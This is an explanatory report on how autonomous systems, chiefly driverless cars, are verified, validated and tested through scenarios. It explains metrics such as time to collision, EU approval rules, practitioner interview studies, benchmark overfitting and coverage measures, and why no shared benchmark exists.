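# Evaluation methods and the lack of shared benchmarks in the verification and validation of autonomous systems

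## What do verification, validation and benchmarking mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to reach a goal people have set, with little human intervention and in surroundings too varied for anyone to program a response to every case. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Other autonomous systems fly, work under the sea or carry plates in restaurants. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call an assembly-line robot automated rather than autonomous, however capable it is, because factory engineers control its surroundings so tightly that they can predict every decision it makes.

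Engineers can test an assembly robot in nearly every situation it will meet, but they can't do that with a car in city traffic. Its developers have to judge it from a sample of situations or from a mathematical model of it. They use simulated and staged traffic scenarios, public leaderboards, formal proof, and crash statistics from the road. Each method has its own measures, and a good result under one is weak evidence of how the system would do under another.

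### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users and the public need in the conditions where it will operate.

Suppose a carmaker specifies that its driverless car must stop before touching any object larger than a shoebox in its lane, at any speed up to 60 km/h. Engineers put boxes, dummies and dustbins on a test track and send the car at them a few hundred times. It stops every time, so they have verified the requirement, at least for those objects. The car goes into service in a windy city and brakes hard for empty plastic bags. It still meets its specification, but passengers lurch forward and drivers behind have to brake too, so it fails validation. More tests of the same kind would not have found the problem, because the mistake is in the specification.

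EU law now covers a similar case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles, includes a test with a "passable object", such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The vehicle must not respond with emergency braking harder than 5 m/s². Once such a requirement is written down, needless braking becomes a verification failure. Much of the progress in this field comes from discovering an unmet need and turning it into a requirement that engineers can check.

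Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect a human driver to act "reasonably", but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as a set of requirements. Numerical targets are easier to write down but can be hard to check. One of their examples requires that accidents stay below one per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To check this directly, a developer would have to run unverified cars on those highways for a very long time. Engineers therefore break the target down into requirements on sensors, actuators and control software, and someone then has to show that meeting these requirements means meeting the original target.

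Software engineers often fit both kinds of check into the V-model, a diagram that pairs each stage of development with a stage of testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) applies it to robots. Unit tests check single functions, integration tests check that components work together, and end-to-end tests check that the whole robot "has been built correctly". Acceptance tests, which need confirmation from users or customers, then check that it is the right robot. The paper maps 247 papers on robot testing and counts only six about acceptance tests.

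Engineers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. They also speak of validating a simulator, which means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A company that says its simulation is validated is therefore not making a claim about its car.

### The system under test

For road vehicles, the system under test is usually an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated limits. Driver assistance performs only part of that task. FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale of automation. At Level 3 the system does all the driving but a person must take over on request, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must operate without that help. The driving task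 includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route.

The stated limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the system. A shuttle's ODD might be one business park in daylight, below 30 km/h and without snow. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets these limits, and the vehicle must detect when it reaches one and stop safely. Two companies can therefore both report that their system handled everything in its ODD, even if one ODD is a business park and the other is a motorway network.

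A typical ADS works in four stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. In the plastic bag example, perception has to distinguish the bag from a rock, prediction has to allow for the wind, and planning has to decide to drive through it. An error in any of these three stages can cause an unnecessary stop, and a bystander can't tell which stage caused it. Leahy and colleagues describe a corresponding problem in verification, where engineers may be able to verify how a system perceives a pedestrian, how it decides to stop, or how it carries out the stop, but combining those results into a claim about the whole car is much harder.

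How each part was made also matters. Engineers write some parts as explicit code. A rule such as "brake if the object is taller than 20 cm" may be a bad rule, but a reviewer can read it, test it at 19 and 21 cm, and sometimes prove what it does for every possible input. A learned component contains no such rule, nor any explicit definition of an object such as a plastic bag. Instead, a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples that developers have collected. Engineers can measure how often the component is right on images kept out of training, but that figure applies only to similar images, and retraining to fix one mistake can introduce others.

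Some newer systems use end-to-end driving, in which one network learns the entire chain from sensor signals to driving path. This can remove the intermediate outputs, such as the object list, that engineers would otherwise check one at a time. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a large carmaker listed 12 challenges in ADS testing. The two they ranked most critical were how to test end-to-end systems and how to tell whether such testing is complete.

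### From a scenario to a verdict

Most tests of an ADS are scenarios, which describe a road layout and how the traffic on it evolves. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, and the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed is called the oracle. Chur and colleagues divide any robot test case into a starting state, an input, an expected outcome and a final state, and a driving scenario fits that division well. In a cut-in, for example, the ego vehicle starts at 90 km/h on a dry road with a car travelling at 54 km/h in the next lane. The input is that car moving into the ego vehicle's lane. The expected outcome might be that the two never touch, and in the final state the ego vehicle should be following at a safe distance.

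"Never touch" is a crude oracle, since a car that misses by ten centimetres passes. Testers therefore also measure how close a run came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision (TTC), the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. In the cut-in above the closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. If the slower car moves over 30 m ahead,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{30\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{m/s}} = 3\ \text{s}.$$

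The TTC calculation assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it can miss situations that most people would consider unsafe. For example, two cars two metres apart, both travelling at exactly 120 km/h, have no finite TTC. When paths cross, the Commission instead divides the ego vehicle's distance to the other road user's line of travel by the ego vehicle's speed. A report that gives a TTC is incomplete unless it states how the testers computed it.

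The same EU rules show how a measure becomes an oracle. For cut-ins, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the TTC at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the strongest braking the rules assume, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers all sit belted, the assumed values are 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold comes to 0.83 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 1.08 s. A collision after the 30 m cut-in, with its 3 s, would count as a failure, provided the other car had been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. Had that car moved over only 10 m ahead, the TTC would have been 1 s and this rule would not have required the ego vehicle to avoid the crash. For a shuttle with standing passengers the assumed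 braking in a cut-in is far gentler, 2.4 m/s², and the threshold rises to about 2.24 s. So a cut-in with a TTC of 2 s can produce a failure for one vehicle and not for the other, even if both end in the same collision.

### Loops and test environments

A tester also has to decide whether the system's actions should affect what happens next in the test. In open-loop evaluation they don't. The system proposes a path, and the tester scores it against recorded data. Suppose the recording shows a human driver rolling over a plastic bag. A planner that would stop there loses marks for departing from the human's path, but the car behind still moves as it did in the recording, so the test can't show whether it would have hit the ego vehicle. In closed-loop evaluation the system drives step by step and the surroundings respond, so the car behind brakes or fails to. Small errors can also build up.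 A planner that drifts five centimetres towards the kerb every second may look fine when each step restarts from the recording, but end up on the pavement when each step starts where the previous one ended.

The environments for these tests run from pure software to ordinary traffic, with a little less simulation at each step.

| Environment | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | An early, simplified model of the algorithm | Everything else |
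| Software-in-the-loop | Executable code, on an ordinary computer | Vehicle electronics, sensors, vehicle motion, traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Final software on the final hardware of one subsystem | The signals going in and out, and the world behind them |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete vehicle, on a test bed or track | Some or all of the surroundings |
| Test track | Vehicle, sensors, road surface | Other road users, often as soft dummies |
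| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Developers return to earlier rows of this table as software and scenarios change, practitioners from nine companies told Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *In the Driver's Seat*. Simulation is cheap, repeatable and safe for dangerous situations, but it reproduces friction, sensor noise and materials imperfectly. Physical tests include these effects as they really occur, but they cost more, take longer and are harder to repeat exactly. Researchers have concentrated on simulation. Chur and colleagues assigned 43 papers to simulation-based testing and 13 to real-world testing. EU regulators do not allow an approval to rest on computer simulation alone.

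### What turns a test into a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, a test environment, a metric, and rules for running and reporting, which different groups share to compare results. Chur and colleagues describe a navigation test that has the first three. A robot travels back and forth between two points in a bounded area with adjustable obstacles, while outside observers record its success rate, average travel time and collisions.

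Two laboratories could both run this test and still be unable to compare their results. They would need to agree on running rules: how many trips make a result, whether the obstacles stand in the same places, whether a team may practise on the course, and whether a nudge from an operator ends the trip. They would also need reporting rules, such as whether a team publishes all its trips or only its best ones, and which software version it used. Without such rules, one team might report 95% success from 20 trips on a course it had tuned for, and another 80% from 500 trips on a course it had never seen, and a reader couldn't tell which robot is better. The laboratories would also have to agree on a metric, because a fast robot that bumps into chairs can't be ranked against a slow one that doesn't until someone decides how many seconds a collision counts for.

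People often use the word "benchmark" for things that lack some of these parts. A dataset, such as camera footage with every pedestrian marked, becomes part of a benchmark once someone decides what the system must predict from it, which portion to withhold from training and how to score the answers. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets terms, formats or procedures. The ISO 29119 series, for example, covers how to organise and document software tests, but a team can follow it without producing a score that anyone else could use.

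A legal approval test comes closer, since it has tasks and a pass mark, but its purpose is to decide whether one type of vehicle may go on the market. Under the EU rules, the approval authority picks the test parameters for each vehicle and drops any scenario outside that vehicle's ODD. The manufacturer may also replace the listed scenario parameters with its own if it documents and justifies them. This is sensible for a decision about one vehicle, but it means that two approved vehicles may have passed rather different tests.

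The same caution applies to the global rules for automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and "a shared method for validating vehicles", which may not amount to a benchmark. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and centred on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

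### The gap in the research literature

In 2022, a systematic review in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* documented the lack of shared benchmarks across all kinds of robots and autonomous systems. The reviewers designed a search query from 26 papers that domain experts had selected, then refined it with help from 50 academics and 15 industry specialists. They ran the query on three academic search engines, which returned 10,735 studies, and kept 195. For each of these, they recorded the models it used, its measures of performance and test adequacy, its tools, and any evidence that the method worked in industry.

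Many of the 195 papers did not rigorously measure how efficient, effective or adequate their proposed method was. Most of those that did used generic measures, such as the number of failures found, the time verification took, or the size of the state space (the set of situations a model can be in). A researcher can use these to compare two tools on the same model, but not to compare a drone with a warehouse robot, or even two drones whose developers modelled them differently. The reviewers saw a trend towards domain-specific measures, but found very little evidence of industrial use and a lack of consolidated benchmarks for the various types of autonomous system.

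The review covered peer-reviewed research, so it could not capture what companies do in private, and it is now four years old. Newer surveys largely agree with it. Chur and colleagues describe robot testing as fragmented and often ad hoc, and *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large learned models for factory robots, reports a lack of unified standards and metrics for complex industrial systems. However, both base these statements on earlier papers, so they are weaker evidence than a new count.

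## Why is there no shared benchmark?

Researchers have asked professional testers of driverless cars what happens inside companies. Their answers suggest several reasons for the lack of a shared benchmark. Some are commercial, but others would remain even if every company wanted to be compared.

### What practitioners complained about in 2022 and 2026

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song and colleagues, July 2026) identifies 13 challenges from interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The challenges fall into four groups: whether the scenarios are adequate, whether simulators and development computers behave like the real car, whether engineers can run tests and diagnose failures, and whether the evidence justifies a release.

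Interviewees reported no generally effective way to define when a car is "safe enough". They combine requirements fixed before a test campaign, mileage targets, scenario coverage and the judgement of experienced engineers. One interviewee arranges the evidence in a safety case, but still found its top-level question hard to settle. Because companies stop testing at different points and for different reasons, they have no common pass mark to report.

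The managing director of a Japanese company with at most ten employees complained most strongly about benchmarks, saying that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. This may affect small firms more, since they have less data of their own to compare with. Interviewees suggested common standards and industry-supported benchmarks that would not require companies to disclose proprietary systems.

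The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through people they knew or had worked with, and their appeals on LinkedIn and X brought in no one. They also relied on what interviewees told them and did not inspect any test records. The study is therefore decent evidence that these problems exist at several companies, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

An earlier, broader study, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022), drew on interviews with developers at ten companies, 100 complete replies to a survey sent to 1,978 people, and a classification of 42 research papers on testing. More than half of the survey respondents worked at research institutes, so the survey percentages describe researchers at least as much as industry.

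| Complaint | Lou and colleagues, 2022 | Song and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situations | 63% rated finding them important or very important | Coverage is incomplete, and nobody knows when it is enough |
| Building good scenarios | 51% wanted better tools for complex ones | Generated scenarios can be unrealistic |
| Time | 48% wanted faster testing | Schedules and equipment limit how much teams test |
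| Labelling data | 68%, the highest of four needs | Not among the 13 challenges |
| Acceptance criteria | Not among the four needs | No general solution |
| Comparable benchmarks | Not among the four needs | Lacking |

Complaints about unforeseen situations, scenario building and time persisted. In 2022 one interviewee described a car that struggled to detect lane lines on California highways at sunset, which the team had not expected when it planned its scenarios. Lou and colleagues noted that a simple cut-in took 258 lines of code in OpenSCENARIO, a common format for describing scenarios.

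The table is weak evidence that the demand for benchmarks is new. The 2022 survey asked people to rate four needs that the researchers had picked from the interviews, and those interviews were mostly about tools and methods. In the survey, 54% of respondents said they took test scenarios from "public benchmarks", but the examples were datasets such as Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset, not full benchmarks.

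### What companies keep private

The most detailed evidence on secrecy concerns crash data. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, all of whom worked with records of crashes, near-crashes and similar events. None reported using such data from outside their own organisation to design vehicles. One remarked on how many cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly recording the same things.

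Earlier writers had blamed privacy law and the cost of moving huge files. The interviewees thought these problems manageable, since most of them already blur faces and their companies have ways to reduce the volume of data. They were more worried about revealing how their cars work. The situations a company chooses to record show what it considers dangerous. One team, for example, looks for people lying on the ground, because a serious collision with a cyclist often ends that way. The recordings can also give clues about unreleased sensors, show where the software fails, and raise questions about who is legally liable. They are also expensive. One interviewee's company had employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

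Sandhaus and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own networks and heard only Western perspectives. People who agree to such interviews are probably more open than their colleagues, so the study may understate how secretive companies are. Disclosure rules have not solved this problem, because companies share little beyond the required minimum.

A public benchmark is possible even if companies keep their data private. Developers of large language models generally keep their training data closed and still compete on shared tests, and Sandhaus and colleagues propose the same arrangement for driving. A carmaker could take a shared test without releasing its crash recordings. The bigger obstacle is that it would have to release its result, and a bad result would show customers and regulators where the car fails.

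### Unlike systems in an open-ended world

Even willing companies would have trouble agreeing on the tasks. Practitioners in the nine-company study said that parking and motorway driving need different scenarios, test environments and evaluation criteria. The differences are larger when other autonomous systems are included. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose case studies included a robotic arm that grabs space debris, a drone that inspects mines without GPS, and a robot-assisted system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Time to collision is a useful measure for the drone, but it can't show how well patients are sorted.

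Even a single ODD contains far too many situations to test. Suppose a cut-in has ten adjustable features, such as the two speeds, the gap, the light and the road surface, and a tester tries five values of each. Testing every combination would take $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, runs. At a minute per run, one simulator would need more than 18 years for the cut-in alone. In *From Research to Practice*, the 21 carmaker practitioners told Song and colleagues that even simple cases involve many dimensions. The study left open what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it and what it would prove about safety.

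A benchmark can test only a sample of the situations a car might meet. This is a serious obstacle to showing that the car is safe, but a smaller one to comparing it with another car. A school exam also covers only part of a subject, but it can still rank students if they all take it under the same conditions and haven't seen the questions beforehand.

Sensors and software cause a more practical difficulty. In a survey by Lou and colleagues, over 68% of respondents worked on systems with at least three of four sensor types (cameras, lidar, radar and GPS). A tester who adds a pedestrian to the camera images has to add the same pedestrian to the lidar and radar data at matching moments, even though the sensors record at different rates. Footage from one car also doesn't show what cameras mounted in different positions on another car would have recorded.

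Simulation can get around much of this. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compared seven driving models in CARLA, an open-source simulator with a standard software interface. Some used one camera and others six, one added lidar, and one received the true positions of objects directly from the simulator. Companies' own test software is less flexible. At the carmaker in *From Research to Practice*, many scenarios were replays of recorded drives that engineers could not fully search or modify. This can be fixed, but someone has to fund the work.

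### Why academic tools rarely reach industry

Song and colleagues selected 17 papers on testing end-to-end systems from 1,389 search results, and staff at the same carmaker reviewed them. Sixteen of the papers proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios. Staff considered most of the methods promising and were especially positive about the one by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, which calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle. The company already used techniques similar to some of the methods.

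Practitioners doubted that the methods were realistic and worried about the work needed to adopt them. A program that searches only for broken requirements, such as speeding, may produce traffic that would never occur. Some methods chain together several generative models, which would take a lot of engineering to fit into existing software. The practitioners also asked for a unified framework in which to compare the methods. With sixteen tools for much the same job and no common test of them, a carmaker can't easily tell which one is worth the work. Farrell and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to transfer techniques from research to practice without common evaluation frameworks. The missing benchmarks are therefore partly responsible for the gap between universities and companies, which is also one of the reasons they are missing.

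Researchers and companies have also worked on different systems. In 2022 all ten interviewees worked on systems with separate modules, while most of the research tested end-to-end models, which practitioners then thought handled complicated traffic poorly. By 2026 the industry had moved towards end-to-end models, and testing them topped the carmaker's list of problems, but the complaints about realism and integration remained.

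### The case against one common test

The strongest evidence against a single published test is that developers, or the models they train, learn the test. NAVSIM is a widely used public benchmark that scores the paths a model plans for recorded street scenes. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that training and test scenes came from different areas, then compared models trained on each version using 7,941 scenes absent from both training sets.

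Three models with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained on the surrounding streets. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5. DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, had a gap of 6.9 points at places where an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere. Some models predicted road layouts that no camera could see. An earlier study found no drop for one model after removing Pittsburgh from the training data, but that study used partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh.

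The leaked locations inflated the scores, but the four models ranked in the same order on both splits. Rankings were less stable in CARLA, where Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one included something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones, and PlanT 2.0, the best learned model on familiar routes, fell below TransFuser++. When a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way, the four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero.

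Tuning cars to tests can also be deliberate. Palao, of the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their driver-assistance systems to do well in its tests and not in real situations, while others had consistently aimed for good performance on real roads. This is an accusation from the examiner, without figures, but manufacturers do have an incentive to tune for the tests because a five-star rating helps to sell cars.

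A single score is hard to interpret when vehicles have different operational design domains (ODDs), even if nobody games it. If a benchmark had 40 city scenarios and 60 motorway scenarios, a city shuttle might pass all 40 city scenarios but be unable to attempt the rest, while a motorway lorry might pass 54 of the 60 motorway scenarios. The lorry would win by 54% to 40% over all 100 scenarios, but the shuttle would win by 100% to 90% if each vehicle were scored only on the scenarios it is designed for. The ranking depends on whether scenarios outside a vehicle's ODD count against it, and neither ranking would help a city choose a shuttle.

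A shared benchmark could also give false assurance. A buyer or a politician may read a high score as proof that a car is safe, when the score covers only the situations that the benchmark's designers thought to include. Practitioners in the nine-company study did not consider even a passed certification test enough to show that testing was complete.

### How a common test could answer these objections

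The usual remedy for overfitting is to hide the test. *Fail2Drive* uses a weaker safeguard. Its rules forbid training on the new routes, scenarios and objects, but anyone can download them, so the benchmark depends on developers' honesty. A hidden test needs an organisation that developers trust to run their software. It also needs new scenarios from time to time, because each score gives developers a little information about the hidden ones.

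Euro NCAP varies its test conditions because, as *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains, a system optimised for narrow test configurations can score well and still do worse under small, realistic changes. Under Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), laboratories check a manufacturer's claimed performance while varying speed, starting position, background clutter, obstruction and glare. A manufacturer can still prepare for these kinds of change, but preparing for glare in general is closer to good engineering than preparing for one test at one speed. Some leaks can be fixed without secrecy. The redrawn NAVSIM split, for example, cuts the overlap from 89.6% to 0.2%.

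When vehicles have different operational design domains (ODDs), a benchmark organiser could drop the scenarios that don't apply to each vehicle, as EU approval authorities already do. Two city shuttles could then be tested on nearly the same scenarios. A city shuttle and a lorry would have almost no scenarios in common, but no benchmark could rank them fairly anyway.

Treating the benchmark as a minimum would reduce false assurance. An interviewee in the nine-company study said that certification scenarios set a minimum level of performance, while human driving statistics provide a higher reference for cars in service. However, a minimum can't show which of two passing cars is better. These replies make a good case for a family of shared tests with published running rules. The case for a single score covering all autonomous vehicles is much weaker, and the objections to it seem right.

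### Which causes are technical, and which are matters of incentive?

Autonomous systems face an open-ended set of situations, and their operational design domains differ. Changing incentives would not remove these technical limits. They restrict what a benchmark can prove but don't prevent one from existing. NIST, the American government's standards and measurement institute, runs a contest called the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition, in which teams control robots in the same simulated warehouse and perform set tasks such as assembly. Researchers do something similar with cars in the CARLA driving simulator.

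Differences in sensors and software are also a technical obstacle, but mostly a matter of engineering cost. Whether companies pay it depends on what they expect to gain, and a company that believes it is ahead gains little from a test that might show otherwise. Overfitting is both a technical and a commercial problem, because better data splits and varied scenarios make it harder, but commercial pressure still gives people a reason to try.

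Incentives probably explain most of the missing comparisons between companies, as opposed to those between research models. That judgement rests largely on two small interview studies, but they agree, and CARLA shows that researchers can run a common test when they want one. Farrell and colleagues list curated benchmark case studies and standard scoring rubrics among the things the field should produce within ten years, but they offer the list as a starting point for research projects, and nobody is committed to carrying it out. Sandhaus and colleagues see a more immediate motive in self-interest, because companies that won't share data still want a say in the standards by which investors, regulators and the public will judge them.

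## How do scenario-based tests work, and when are their verdicts valid?

### From a sentence to a runnable test

To test how a car handles a cut-in, engineers first have to turn a verbal description of the situation into numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel et al., 2018) defines three levels of scenario description that later papers widely use. A functional scenario describes the situation in an agreed vocabulary, for example "on a straight, dry motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has a single value from each range.

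| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 60 to 130 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40 to 120 km/h, and below the ego vehicle's | 54 km/h |
| Gap between them at the cut-in | 5 to 80 m | 30 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 3 s |

The word "slower" is now a condition linking two parameters. Engineers can also attach a probability distribution to each range, so that a program later picks common gaps more often than rare ones. Only the concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. It doesn't specify what the ego vehicle does, because the test is meant to find that out, and it becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour.

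Menzel and colleagues arrived at the three levels by going through ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. No single description works for every purpose, because experts discussing hazards need plain language, software needs a formal notation, technical requirements need ranges, and repeatable tests need fixed values. According to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), Neurohr and colleagues later added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels.

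Even the word "concrete" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete in their attributes from those concrete in their trajectories. The four numbers in the table fix attributes, but not how sharply the other car swerves at the start of its lane change. Two laboratories could therefore test different swerves and still report that they ran the same scenario.

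### How testers choose among the variants

A tester can divide each parameter's range as finely as they like, so one logical scenario yields an unlimited number of concrete ones. Only a few of these reveal much about the system under test, and the tester has to find them.

Some scenarios come from recorded traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracts concrete scenarios from recordings of German motorways to match the situations in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Values taken from real traffic are realistic, but ordinary driving contains few near-crashes, and crash reports contain more. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn written reports from California's motor vehicle department into 33 scenario files, then varied the behaviour, paths and weather in them to make 4,373. Running these on Autoware, an open-source driving system,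 produced 1,788 unexpected behaviours. That total includes jerky or unintelligent driving as well as unsafe driving, so it isn't a count of crashes.

Experts also write scenarios from hazard analyses and regulations. They often choose values at the edge of a requirement. For example, if a car has to cope with gaps down to 10 m, they test gaps of 10 m, slightly more and slightly less. This method misses any scenario the experts don't think of.

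Systematic sampling depends less on imagination, although someone still has to choose the parameters. The simplest version tests every point on a grid covering the parameter ranges. This takes a lot of computing and can still miss cases more critical than any on the grid, according to work cited in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because it only requires each pair of values from different parameters to appear together at least once. For ten parameters with five values each, that takes at least 25 runs and in practice a few dozen, compared with about 9.8 million for every combination. It can still miss a failure that requires three particular values at once, such as a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry.

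Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, define such a search by the system under test, the space of possible inputs, a fitness function that scores each run, and an oracle that uses the score to decide whether the run passed or failed. For the cut-in, the fitness could be the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the run, and the search would favour lower values because the tester is looking for danger. Their genetic algorithm would then search as follows.

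1. The program draws a random set of concrete cut-ins from the ranges.
2. It runs each one in a simulator and computes its fitness.
3. It picks "parents" by comparing a few scenarios at a time and taking the most dangerous.
4. It mixes the parents' values to make new scenarios (crossover) and slightly changes some of the results (mutation).
5. It runs the new scenarios, ranks them, and replaces some of the weakest with random ones so that the search doesn't get stuck in one corner.
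6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out, then uses the oracle to pick out the failures from everything it ran.

Suppose one parent scenario has a closing speed of 12 m/s and a gap of 30 m at the cut-in, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of 2.5 s, and the other has 8 m/s and 16 m, which gives 2 s. A child that inherits the 12 m/s speed and the 16 m gap has a TTC of 1.3 s, so it is more dangerous than either parent. Sorokin and colleagues run every candidate in several simulators because simulators can produce different results for the same road.

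Crossover combines two dangerous scenarios in the hope of producing a worse one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that such searches can't guarantee finding the most critical case. The searches can also find the same failure repeatedly. Of 330 scenarios from the tool DoppelTest, 52 ended in accidents, but these covered only four distinct situations. The other accident scenarios differed only in objects that didn't affect what the ego vehicle should do.

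### Measures of danger other than time to collision

What a search finds depends on its fitness function, and TTC has many rivals. One is the required deceleration, the steady braking that would just avoid a crash. If the car ahead holds its speed, this is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the gap. The concrete cut-in in the table, with its closing speed of 10 m/s and TTC of 3 s, needs only 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking.

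The same logical scenario also allows an ego vehicle at 130 km/h to meet a car that pulls over at 40 km/h, 80 m ahead. The closing speed is 25 m/s and the TTC is 3.2 s, so by TTC this encounter is slightly safer than the 30 m cut-in. But the ego vehicle has to brake at 3.9 m/s², more than twice as hard. The rankings differ because the required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at a similar TTC the faster approach needs harder braking. A search would therefore select the 30 m cut-in if it minimises TTC, but the 80 m one if it maximises required deceleration.

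Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Suppose a cyclist clears the ego vehicle's lane 0.8 s before the car passes at a steady 36 km/h. The two were never on a collision course, so there is no finite TTC and the required deceleration is zero, but the PET of 0.8 s captures how close they came. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also criticizes TTC and related metrics for treating only colliding road users as critical, and for needing a threshold to classify anything. PET needs a threshold too, and a tester can compute it only after the encounter is over.

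*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, lists more than thirty such measures. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), Singh, Weng and colleagues tested how far such metrics agree. They applied 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, in 51 variants, to the same recordings of ordinary motorway driving, crashes and near-misses. Some metrics are in seconds and others in metres, so the researchers first converted each output into a risk class. Agreement between pairs of metrics averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), with a standard deviation of 0.26.

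Singh and colleagues compared the metrics only for one vehicle following another on a straight road, partly because every metric could handle that situation. If the metrics disagree this much there, they are unlikely to agree better at a busy junction. A company's report of "no critical events" therefore means little unless the company names the metric and threshold it used.

### Why there is no agreed measure of coverage

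For ordinary software, coverage partly indicates whether a team has run enough tests. If tests execute 900 of a program's 1,000 lines, line coverage is 90%. Traffic has no comparable list of situations, so a team running scenario-based tests has to define its own total before it can calculate a percentage.

The same test runs can give very different coverage figures, depending on how a team defines coverage. Suppose a team runs 50 cut-ins in dry daylight, each with a different ego speed and gap. It divides both ranges into ten intervals, which makes 100 cells, and its runs fall into 50 of them, so coverage is 50%. With twenty intervals per range, there are 400 cells and coverage drops to 12.5%. If the team also includes night, there are 800 cells and coverage is 6.25%. If it instead counts written requirements and has only one about cut-ins, coverage is 100%.

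Researchers measure coverage against different totals. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a systematic review, found 26 relevant papers, of which twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight of predefined scenarios, and six of "situations", meaning the conditions inside and outside the vehicle it might face. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes further measures based on the operational design domain (ODD), sequences of manoeuvres and parameter values. It also repeats a view from software engineering that no single definition is best, which seems right because the measures have different uses. Requirements coverage can show that the team has tested everything in the specification, while parameter coverage can reveal that nobody has tested a short gap at high speed.

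Tests also need to cover different road layouts, and random driving covers them poorly. Li and colleagues note that the ten maps supplied with the CARLA simulator contain only two roundabouts in total, so a system could drive random routes there for a long time and rarely encounter one.

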